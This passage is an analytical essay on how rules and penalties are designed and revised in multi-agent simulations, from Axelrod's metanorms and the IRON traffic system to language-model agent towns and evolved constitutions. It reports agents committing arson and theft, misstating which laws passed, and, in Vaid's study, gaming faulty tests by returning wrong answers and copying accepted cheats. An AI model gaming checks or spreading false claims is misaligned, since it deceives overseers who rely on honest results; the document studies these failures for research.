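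Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, with only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. The results are a poor guide to how current models would behave, but the game would give any agent that cares only about its own tokens an incentive to leave punishment to others.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One proposed solution is a metanorm, a norm that agents should enforce other norms. Under a metanorm, an agent that sees a violation and does nothing can itself be punished. Robert Axelrod tested the idea in a simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

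His 20 agents have two traits, boldness and vengefulness. An agent that breaks the norm gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. The chance that each of the others sees the violation changes from one opportunity to the next, and bold agents take bigger risks. A witness can punish the offender, in which case the offender loses 9 points and the witness loses 2. Every four rounds, the program copies the more successful agents and removes the less successful ones, with occasional random changes.

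If all 19 other agents punished every offence they saw, an offender's expected loss would be 171 points (19 × 9) multiplied by the chance that each agent sees the offence. The 3-point gain from breaking the norm would exceed that loss only if the chance were below 3/171, or about 2%. But punishing lowers a witness's own score, so vengeful agents leave fewer copies. As vengefulness declines, boldness grows, and the norm collapses.

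Axelrod then let agents punish witnesses who had failed to punish, with the same losses of 9 and 2 points. The norm survived in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm almost always held, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The metanorm at first works so well that agents break the norm only when they are very unlikely to be seen, so a witness who doesn't punish an offender is also unlikely to be seen. Forgiving agents then do slightly better than vengeful ones, and enforcement gradually weakens until agents once again benefit from breaking the norm.

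Oddly, the norm lasted much longer when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for breaking it from 3 to 10. More agents broke it, which gave the others more chances to catch those who failed to punish. A norm that agents rarely break may therefore have weaker support than it seems, because they rarely have to enforce it.

The original result also relied on extreme punishments. In a single round, an agent could lose up to 3,078 points for failing to punish, compared with a gain of 3 from breaking the norm. When Galan and Izquierdo made the penalty for not punishing ten times milder, which they considered more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly.

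*The evolution of metanorms* describes another replication, which generally supported Axelrod. The two replications also disagree about whether agents that punish offenders must be equally ready to punish passive witnesses. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm is unlikely to last without that link, but the other replication's results did not support this.

Agents in a simulated town don't evolve over generations, so neither result carries over directly. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language models reportedly enforced metanorms, but nobody has tried a metanorm in CoordX World. Agents there left about two-thirds of crimes unreported, and a penalty for silent witnesses might have raised the report rate above the 38% needed with the signed record. It would also have given agents a reason to report things they had not seen. For crimes that have their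 own tool, it would be simpler for designers to have the program file the report, since its log already identifies the offender.

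## Revising the rules while the simulation runs

Designers of an open-ended world rarely stop at one rule. They add one after a theft, another after a fire, and another after a wave of false pleas for money. Rules written one incident at a time can form a sound set, as they did in a program that regulated a simulated road junction. But that program also tested its rules and dropped the ones that failed. Its task was also easy, because collisions are simple to detect and the cars did not look for ways around the rules.

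### Why designers don't write every rule beforehand

The obvious alternative is to work out a complete set of rules before the simulation starts. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied this for robots that share a space. In their model, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which bans an action in certain states. They pick out the states that agents may need to reach and call a law useful if every agent has a plan that obeys the law for getting from any of these states to any other. The plan must be certain to work whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

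A law can fail this test by being too loose or too strict. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) gives a pair of traffic rules that fail in both ways. Suppose a northbound car and a westbound car reach a junction together, so the northbound car has the other on its right and the westbound car has the other on its left. After a crash, a designer might forbid what each driver did by requiring drivers to stop for a car on their left and also for a car on their right.

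| Rules in force | Northbound car | Westbound car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes | Goes | Crash |
| Stop for a car on the left | Goes | Stops | Both get across |
| Stop for a car on the right | Stops | Goes | Both get across |
| Both rules | Stops | Stops | Neither gets across |

Either rule alone would have prevented the crash, but together they leave both cars waiting forever. Only two of the four possible combinations of these rules are useful, and the designer can't find them by judging each rule separately.

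With *k* possible bans there are 2^*k* possible sets, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete, so there is probably no general shortcut. A program can check a proposed law in a time that grows only as a power of *n*, the number of states an agent can be in, but nobody knows a method that finds one that quickly in every case.

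In their proof, they construct an agent that has to pass through a series of steps, each with up to three actions that could work. Every action works only if the law bans its opposite, which the agent may need at a later step. The difficulty arises because a ban that makes one step possible can block another.

A program can find a useful law quickly if an agent's state divides into separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. Shoham and Tennenholtz also point out that a slow method is acceptable because designers need to find the law only once, before anything runs.

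The method needs a complete description of the states, the actions and their effects, and nobody can write one for a town of language-model agents that send each other free text. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation. The method also assumes that every agent obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens if some don't.

Their work does show what designers can gain by planning rules together. In one example, robots move around an *n* by *n* grid. The simplest safe law makes every robot follow the same winding route through all the squares. Robots never collide, even if they can't see each other, but a robot heading for a neighbouring square may have to travel around almost the whole grid, taking about *n*² steps.

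A better law has eight clauses and requires robots to detect others nearby. It lays one-way streets over the grid and sets priorities at the junctions. On a large grid with few robots, a journey that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes about 3*n* steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that the clause about waiting and turning inside the blocks between streets may look strange, but their results depend on it. A designer who responded to collisions one by one would be unlikely to think of it.

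Many useful laws may exist for the same world, and some restrict agents more than necessary. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) therefore proposed looking for the useful law with the fewest constraints, which leaves agents more room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

### A program that writes a rule after each crash

*Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) introduced IRON, a system that automatically adds prohibitions after a simulation has started. IRON monitors a simulated junction of two roads on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Three cars enter at every time step, or tick, and follow random routes. The traffic is dense enough to cause frequent collisions, and IRON starts with no rules.

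When two cars collide, IRON records what was in the three cells to the left, front and right of one car a tick earlier. It then creates a rule that any car with the same surroundings must stop, in effect a ban on moving. IRON sends the rule to all the cars, which break rules with a fixed probability.

IRON scores each rule on two questions. The first is whether obeying it works. If cars obeyed the rule *G* times without a collision and *B* times with one, its effectiveness is

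*G* / (*G* + 5*B*)

The other is whether cars need the rule at all, which IRON judges from the times they broke it. If *H* violations led to a collision and *N* did not, the need for the rule is

2*H* / (2*H* + *N*)

Suppose cars obey a rule 20 times with one collision and break it 10 times with three collisions. The rule's effectiveness is 19/24, or about 0.79, and its need is 6/13, or about 0.46. IRON keeps a running average of both scores and drops a rule if either average stays below 0.2.

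IRON also merges rules that perform well. For example, several rules may require a car to stop for another car crossing from the left, and differ only in what is in the cell to its right. IRON replaces them with one rule that ignores the right-hand cell. If the broader rule later performs badly, IRON splits it up again.

In a typical run where cars broke 30% of the rules that applied to them, the first collision happened at tick 13, and IRON added its last new rule at tick 3,215. By tick 3,349, it had merged its rules into four, each requiring a car to stop in one situation. These four stayed the same for the next 10,000 ticks.

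| Situation | Effectiveness | Need |
|---|---|---|
| A car on the left is heading across | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cars on the left and in front are both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Cars in front and on the right are both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A car directly in front is heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The first rule is a convention of giving way to the left. The last is a precaution, since driving close behind another car rarely causes a crash. IRON tried only 16 rules to find this set, although its language allows 216 rules, which can form more than 10^65 possible sets.

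All 100 runs with this rate of violations settled on a set of rules that prevented collisions as long as cars obeyed it, as did all runs at the other rates tested up to 50%. Beyond that, more and more runs failed to settle, and above 80% none settled. At the lower rates, 100 runs produced about 20 different sets, so more than one set worked. Traffic also kept moving under IRON's rules, with a journey that should take 19 ticks taking 27 on average, compared with 46 under traffic lights.

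This is good evidence that a set of rules built from separate incidents can work, but neither of IRON's scores includes time spent waiting. In the case of the two cars that both have to stop, a car that breaks its rule crashes only if the other breaks its rule too. If each car breaks its rule 30% of the time, three violations in ten end in a crash, and the need score is 0.46, as in the example above. That is well over the level at which IRON drops a rule, so it could keep both. Morales and colleagues had to measure journey times separately to find out whether the rules were delaying cars.

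The need score also depends on disobedience. If every car obeyed a rule, *H* and *N* would both be zero and IRON could not calculate a score for it. Designers who use a gate have the same problem, because they can't observe whether a refused action would have done harm.

IRON's other advantages would be hard to reproduce in a town. Its designers specified in advance how to recognise a collision, and a collision is visible at once. Its cause is nearly always one tick earlier and one cell away, whereas a punch in the Grok town could be a response to an insult from hours before. Morales and colleagues list tracing causes through longer sequences as future work.

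Most importantly, the cars have no aims that a rule could frustrate, so displacement can't happen. They break rules at random, at the same rate for every rule. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) later looked for traffic rules that agents would have a rational reason to obey, which removes part of this assumption.

### Changing the penalty

A designer can also keep a rule and change the penalty for breaking it. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, did this for cars on a two-lane circular road with a 50 km/h speed limit enforced by a fine. Each type of driver has a maximum amount it would pay to go faster.

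Suppose 60% of drivers would pay up to €20 to speed, 30% would pay up to €30 and 10% would pay nothing. A fine of €10 leaves 90% of drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of €25 leaves 30%, and a fine of €35 leaves none. These percentages are upper limits on how many drivers actually speed, since a driver stuck behind a slow car can't speed whatever the fine is.

The highest fine isn't always the best one, because the road's operator wants short journeys and few stopped cars, and obedience matters only if it helps with those. The program therefore records how often the operator's goals are met when drivers obey the limit and when they break it, separately for light and heavy traffic and for roads with and without an obstacle. It uses these figures and the drivers' preferences to choose the next fine. In a traffic simulator, this approach found good fines faster than methods that ignored that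 information. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, by the same researchers, uses a similar record to decide when to revise a rule itself.

Measuring the outcome as well as obedience also helps to reveal displacement, which a count of violations alone would miss.

The record can still mislead designers. If drivers keep to the limit mainly because the road is jammed, obedience will seem to cause jams. Analyzing light and heavy traffic separately helps, but designers can only make this kind of correction for causes they measured. The method also assumes that drivers are rational and have known budgets. Anchor, which kept breaking rules after nearly every penalty in CoordX World, doesn't fit that description, so a higher fine might not have deterred it.

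### Evolving a constitution

Language models make it possible to revise rules written in ordinary sentences. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents on a small grid for 40 turns. The agents form two teams and gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects, but they can also attack or steal. Every ten turns, the program removes the agent that has contributed least, so hurting a rival can help an agent survive.

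All six agents receive the same constitution, a short list of rules in order of priority. After each trial, the program gives a language model the constitution and its results and asks for a better version. It keeps three populations of constitutions, copies the best ones between them every five rounds and stops after 30 rounds. The score is

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*

where *P* is the share of the projects completed, *V* the share of agents alive at the end and *C* a measure of conflict that reaches its maximum of 1 at ten attacks or thefts. A negative result counts as zero. Since the program always removes four agents, *V* can't exceed one third and the best possible score is 0.6.

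The table gives averages over ten runs. "Social actions" are messages and gifts.

| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and survive | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

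The evolved constitution scored more than twice as high as the hand-written one, but it was no better at preventing harm. Agents told to "be harmless" also never attacked or stole. The whole difference came from productivity. The evolved rules required agents to deposit immediately whatever they were carrying and to send a message only about a rich find, while agents with the hand-written rules spent most of their turns talking.

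Concrete instructions probably account for much of the evolved rules' advantage, as they may have for the improvement in GovSim, where the added sentence included the safe catch. But the comparison also favours the evolved rules, because they came out of 30 rounds of feedback, while the hand-written constitution contained nothing specific to this game. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they reproduce doesn't include the scoring formula. It also includes a limit of one carried resource per agent at a time, which isn't in the game's specification. A fairer test would give a person or a stronger model the same feedback and number of attempts.

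The published rules of the game don't fit the results either. With one action per turn and one agent removed every ten turns, the six agents have at most 180 actions between them. Each gathering action yields one unit, but completing 91% of both projects should take about 270 units. Perhaps agents can gather more at a time than the description allows. All four constitutions presumably ran on the same program, so their ranking may still be right, but the percentages are doubtful.

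The search selects constitutions by their score, which can rank a violent society above a peaceful one. If a constitution led agents to finish both projects while constantly attacking each other, and two agents survived, it would score 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, well above the peaceful hand-written one. The score also leaves out lying, so the search doesn't penalize it.

Exceptions to a ban need particular care. Claude's constitution ruled out attacks and theft "unless absolutely necessary", and its agents committed about one such act per run. The evolved version allows them only if another agent has attacked in the same turn. That exception did no harm in the tests because no agent attacked first. In a mixed population, one aggressive agent could set off the kind of retaliation that kept violence going in the Grok town. Under another of the project's constitutions, "Aggressive Defender", agents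 escalated into full conflict, and it scored 0.05. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing larger populations and other environments. Adding a few agents that ignore the rules would be at least as informative.

### Agents as lawmakers

In Emergence World, the agents could revise the rules. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, the mixed town 15 and the Gemini town 12, while the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns added none. Among the three towns with survivors, those that added more articles had fewer crimes.

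The articles are unlikely to explain the low crime in the Claude town. According to Akkil and colleagues, the Claude agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, when they had no crimes to respond to. Their articles covered subjects such as a tax on inactivity, accountability for wagers and standards for testable claims, which have little to do with violence. The GPT-5-mini town passed nothing and still had only two crimes. A more likely explanation is that the Claude agents were inclined both to follow rules and to write them.

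A new article was also a weak rule. The prompt directed agents to the town hall to learn more about the constitution, so an agent that never went there might not read the article. Akkil and colleagues point out that their count doesn't measure whether agents obeyed the laws they had passed. It also doesn't measure whether the laws were good. IRON scored its rules and dropped the ones that failed, but Emergence World didn't do this automatically, and the Claude agents voted for nearly every proposal.

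In the mixed town, agents could not always rely on what others told them about the law. Flora announced that Article 15 was active, although the records showed that the town had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal failed, an agent who had voted on it claimed that it had passed.

Even a successful vote did not always take effect. The mixed town approved the addition of a new agent called Lux, and the system agent that carries out decisions marked the proposal as implemented. Other agents prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared.

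The Claude town's laws on testable claims may even have encouraged the false statements that some agents later spread as experiments. This is a small example of a problem that Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition is meant to identify, where a rule that seems sensible on its own has a bad effect on what other agents can do.

### The vote on Mira's removal

The most widely noticed decision by these lawmakers was a vote to delete the agent Mira. In the company's announcement, Akkil and colleagues write that Mira cast the deciding vote itself, after a breakdown in governance and in its relationships. They report that Mira described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

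The research paper does not mention this case, so this account relies on the company's announcement, which doesn't name the town. If the vote took place in one of the five published runs, it was in the Grok town or the mixed town, because all ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns and the GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes.

The rules also meant that Mira could not bring about the removal alone. Under the 70% rule, its vote could be decisive in a full town only if six others already supported the removal. With fewer agents alive, the number would be smaller, but Mira would still have been agreeing to something most of the others wanted. The diary entry doesn't establish why Mira agreed, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any action.

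If this happened in the mixed town, the vote would have removed one of the two agents responsible for more than 90% of the town's violations. It would be a rare case of agents using their own laws to stop an offender, with the offender's consent. Emergence AI has released the proposal and vote records, which should show who proposed the removal and the stated reason.

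## What good behaviour after a new rule shows, and what can end it

When a town has fewer violations after a new rule, whether designers or agents wrote it, that is some evidence that the rule works, but it is usually weaker than it seems. Rare violations can be absent by chance, and bad spells often end on their own. A real improvement can also disappear later, even if the rule stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents rarely broke a written rule when working alone, but nearly all of them broke it after seeing a teammate get away with it.

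### The rule of three

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* on each action, and the actions are independent. The chance of a clean record over *n* actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

After a large number *n* of independent trials with no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand independent actions without a violation are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

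The agent Kade ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two of the Emergence World towns. In the town where every agent ran on Claude, Kade took 1,826 actions without a hard violation, so its underlying rate there could have been as high as 0.16%. In the mixed town it committed three violations in 4,122 actions, or 0.07%. Akkil and colleagues present this as an example of normative drift, in which the agents around Kade changed how closely it followed norms. But 0.07% is less than half of the 0.16% that was possible in the all-Claude town, so Kade's record alone does not prove that anything changed.

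Another calculation gives the same answer. Kade took 69% of its actions in the mixed town. If Kade broke rules at the same rate in both places, each violation had a 69% chance of happening in the mixed town, and all three would happen there about a third of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33).

The record of all the Claude agents seems more convincing at first. The two in the mixed town committed those same three violations in 8,168 actions, a rate of 0.04%, while the ten in the Claude town committed none. Akkil and colleagues do not give the Claude town's total number of actions, but if the other nine agents were as active as Kade, it was about 18,000. The rule of three then puts the rate there below 0.016%, less than half the mixed town's rate. That assumption also puts 31% of the Claude agents' actions in the mixed town, so if violations were equally likely per action in both towns, all three would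 fall in the mixed town only 3% of the time.

### Violations come in clusters

That calculation wrongly treats the three violations as separate events. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These violations were all part of one quarrel, and a single quarrel would fall in the mixed town by chance 31% of the time, so most of the apparent evidence of a change disappears.

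Clustering weakens the rule of three in the same way. If what matters is whether an agent gets into a quarrel on a given day, Kade's time in the Claude town was closer to 15 trials than to 1,826. Fifteen clean days are compatible with trouble on up to 18% of days. Even 15 trials may be too many, because an agent's memories carry over from one day to the next.

A clean record is also evidence only about the situations an agent has met. Kade had no serious reason to retaliate in the Claude town, where nobody committed arson. It might have responded to arson there exactly as it did in the mixed town, which would mean that its disposition was the same in both.

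The rule of three also holds only if the rate stays constant. The Claude town had no flags for deception in its first nine days, which would imply flags on at most 28% of days if the rate stayed the same. The classifier then flagged at least one action on seven of the next eight dates in the log. Some of the later flags were for openly planned experiments with false claims, but the change was still abrupt, and the designers had not altered the rules.

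### Bad spells often end by themselves

Designers usually add a late prohibition after an unusually bad spell. If the spell was partly bad luck, the next one will probably be closer to average whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Let *m* be the average number of violations per day, *x* the number on the bad day, and *r* the correlation between one day and the next. The expected number on the following day is roughly

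*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

If violations average 20 a day, a bad day has 60, and the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, the expected count for the day after the bad one is 40. A rule introduced between the two days would seem to have cut violations by a third even if it had no effect.

In the Gemini town, the classifier flagged more than 100 actions on each of four days, including the final day. After the other three, the daily count went from 103 to 105, from 105 to 43, and from 104 to 57. A designer who added a rule that had no effect on the evening of the second or third of these days would have seen flags fall by 59% or 45% the next day.

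In the mixed town, the count was 61 on 11 April and 34 on 12 April, then 1 and 2 on the last two dates. A ban added on the evening of 12 April would have seemed very effective. But seven of the ten agents died during that run, which may explain much of the drop.

Separate runs of the same town can differ even more. In CoordX World, the three runs of Study 1 with no enforcement had 33, 4 and 0 crimes. If a designer had added a useless rule after the first run and then got either of the other two, crime would have fallen by at least 88%. The two towns with less crime were also the ones that collapsed, so they had fewer agents left to commit crimes. In Study 2, five runs with the signed record and identical penalties had 123, 89, 33, 13 and 2 crimes. A designer who changed nothing after the worst run could have expected about 34 crimes in the next, the average of the other four.

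Because of this variation, Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that studies of agent societies need several runs of each condition. Fixing the random seed repeats the engine's random choices, but the language model can still respond differently each time.

Violations with a lasting cause, such as a profile that calls for conflict, will probably continue until someone removes the cause. A fall in violations after a new rule is therefore stronger evidence that the rule worked if violations had been high for a long time or were still rising than if they had spiked for a single day.

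### Neighbours can change an agent's behaviour

Akkil and colleagues compared each model's rate of hard violations, as a percentage of all actions, in the mixed town and in the town where every agent used that model.

| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

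Only Grok's change is large. Claude's figure comes from Kade's one quarrel, and GPT-5-mini's mixed-town figure comes from five violations. If Flora set 56 fires instead of the 28 in the breakdown, Gemini's mixed-town rate would be about 4.7%, and its fall would be smaller.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents. This is plausible, because two of the ten agents committed 91% of the violations in the breakdown. But the same paper describes the mixed town's two Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority", which doesn't fit that breakdown.

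Some of the fall in Grok's rate may also come from a change in which characters it ran. In the mixed town, Grok ran Blackbox, Anvil and Genome, while Gemini ran Anchor and Flora. Anchor and Flora had both taken part in the Grok town's first quarrels, and Anchor's profile called for conflict. Anyone with the released logs could check this explanation by comparing Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in the two towns.

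The written bans failed badly in a town of ten Grok agents, but a designer who saw only the mixed town would conclude that they worked well on Grok agents.

### Seeing a violation succeed

Vaid provides much stronger evidence about the influence of other agents, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, though these agents were solving programming problems rather than living in a town. Each problem came with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

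In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code from the previous round, with a label showing whether the program had accepted it. When that code included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the prompt telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the prompt included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record when it did not. One sentence elsewhere in the prompt was enough to undermine a written ban, as with the line about punching and influence in Emergence World.

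Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That is far below 94%, but nearly five times the rate for agents working alone.

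Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. When agents see a cheat accepted, they can infer that the system tolerates cheating, and they can also learn how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission, but agents can still see the method. Deleting rejected cheats from the record is the obvious remedy, but nobody has tested it. A simulated town that publishes its refused or punished crimes could have the same problem.

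Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had succeeded. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the program had already accepted it. This suggests that late prohibitions may work poorly, since they come after someone has done what they forbid, and often after it has succeeded. However, a ban from the designers may influence agents more than a teammate's warning does.

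Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' code. When the networks started with one planted cheater and no labels on anyone's code, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The rule of three would put their rate of cheating below 0.1%, but that low rate may reflect something about the second problem, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would cheat on a third.

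The models differed greatly in whether they copied accepted cheats. Vaid used gpt-5.6-luna for most of the experiments, and it copied them, as did all the other OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If those cases were independent trials, its rate of copying would be below 3.6%. But most of these experiments repeated 14 problems six times each, and if each problem counts as one trial, the limit is about 19%. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

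### When enforcement stops

Agents that behave well because a rule is enforced may stop when enforcement ends. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this in a version of Smallville with roads and traffic lights. Its agents used a series of prompts to judge the risk, benefit and legitimacy of breaking a rule before deciding whether to break it.

In one scenario, a café caught fire and the agents fled, often crossing against a red light. The researchers then repeated the fire with two scripted traffic officers on the escape route. Agents running on GPT-4o obeyed the officers 94% of the time at supervised crossings. The violation rate was 5% within three tiles of an officer and 65% beyond 12 tiles. At the café exit, which had no officer, agents broke the rules as often as they had when there were no officers anywhere.

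The next day, both the officers and the fire were gone, and commuters broke the rules at 4% to 9% of opportunities. The rate was about the same on the day after the fire when there had been no officers, so Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers had no lasting effect. But with the fire over, commuters had little reason to cross on red. To test whether obedience outlasts enforcement, the researchers would need to remove the officers while the fire was still burning. Elsewhere, they say that the influence of authority persists after enforcement ends, which this result does not support.

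The prompts also largely determined how the agents responded to officers. The prompts had the model rate the risk of punishment at 70 to 95 out of 100 when an officer was within three tiles, and at 5 to 15 when none was in view. The legitimacy score likewise depended on the current situation and not on memories of the previous day, so an officer seen yesterday could have little effect on an agent's decision today. Agents that could use memory more freely might behave differently.

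Good behaviour behind a gate can be just as fragile. In Study 4 of CoordX World, the gate blocked 69 attempted crimes over five runs with an honest operator, and Anchor committed 71 crimes in the five runs where the operator cheated. Designers thinking of removing a gate should therefore look at the number of blocked attempts. If it stays high, the crimes will probably begin as soon as the gate is gone.

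### A new model, new tools or a longer memory

Designers sometimes have to change the model because its developer retires it, as happened with the original town's Grok model. Clean trials under a text rule are evidence about the model that was tested, so it makes sense to reset the count to zero after a change of model.

Agents also have no chance to misuse tools they have not yet found. Akkil and colleagues counted how many of Emergence World's 117 standard non-criminal tools at least three agents had used by the end. The figure was 82% in the mixed town, the highest of the five, and 73% in the Claude town. Even after 15 days, a record without incidents was little evidence of how agents would use the remaining tools.

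Memory can preserve bad habits as well as good ones. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved one problem after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, then solved a second with an empty record. When both problems were part of the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen a cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Most of the effect disappeared when the full conversation was removed, so clearing an agent's history may help after a violation. But it could also erase the history that had kept a well-behaved agent following the rules.

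In a long simulation, memories also accumulate. Kade retaliated after six days of Flora's arson campaign. Agents in Emergence World could write core beliefs into a part of the prompt called their soul, which they were supposed to treat as overriding everything else. An agent that recorded a grudge or a vow never to steal there would see it on every later turn. Nobody has measured how either affects obedience to a rule.

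### A test that could show what a rule does

Comparing one town before and after a rule cannot separate the rule's effect from everything else that changes. The best test would be to save a town's state just before the designers add the rule, run many copies from that point, and add the rule to a random half of them. Every copy would start with the same habits, grudges and recent spell of bad behaviour, so regression to the mean would affect both halves equally.

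The number of copies matters a lot. A standard approximation for the number needed in each half is

*n* ≈ 16 × *s*²/*d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the number of violations per run and *d* is the difference the designers want to detect. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The five signed-record runs in Study 2 averaged 52 crimes, with a standard deviation that was also about 52. To detect a rule that halves crime, *d* is 26, and the test needs about 64 runs with the rule and 64 without. Crime counts are lopsided, so this is only a rough guide, but five runs of each are clearly too few. The larger test need not be expensive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues set a limit of 14 dollars for some of their two-day runs, and at that price 128 runs would come to about 1,800 dollars.

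Vaid's experiments are mostly a good model for testing a new rule. They changed one thing at a time, fixed the main measure and predictions in advance, and used reviewers who did not know which condition each submission came from. But every agent received the ban on cheating, so the experiments show what weakened the ban, not how much it reduced cheating. Measuring a rule's effect also requires some agents that never receive the rule.

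Both halves should then face situations that have not yet arisen in the town. Researchers could burn down an agent's home, cut the supply of credits, add a useful but harmful tool, or let agents see a neighbour benefit from a violation. Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World so that researchers can stage such shocks, including sudden scarcity and one agent turning malicious. Violations per provocation would be a more useful measure than violations per action, because most actions, such as writing in a diary, give an agent no chance to steal. Researchers should also adjust for deaths, since a town with three survivors will usually have less crime than a town with ten.

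Finally, the researchers need to count substitute harms as well as the forbidden act, using a list they wrote before the test.
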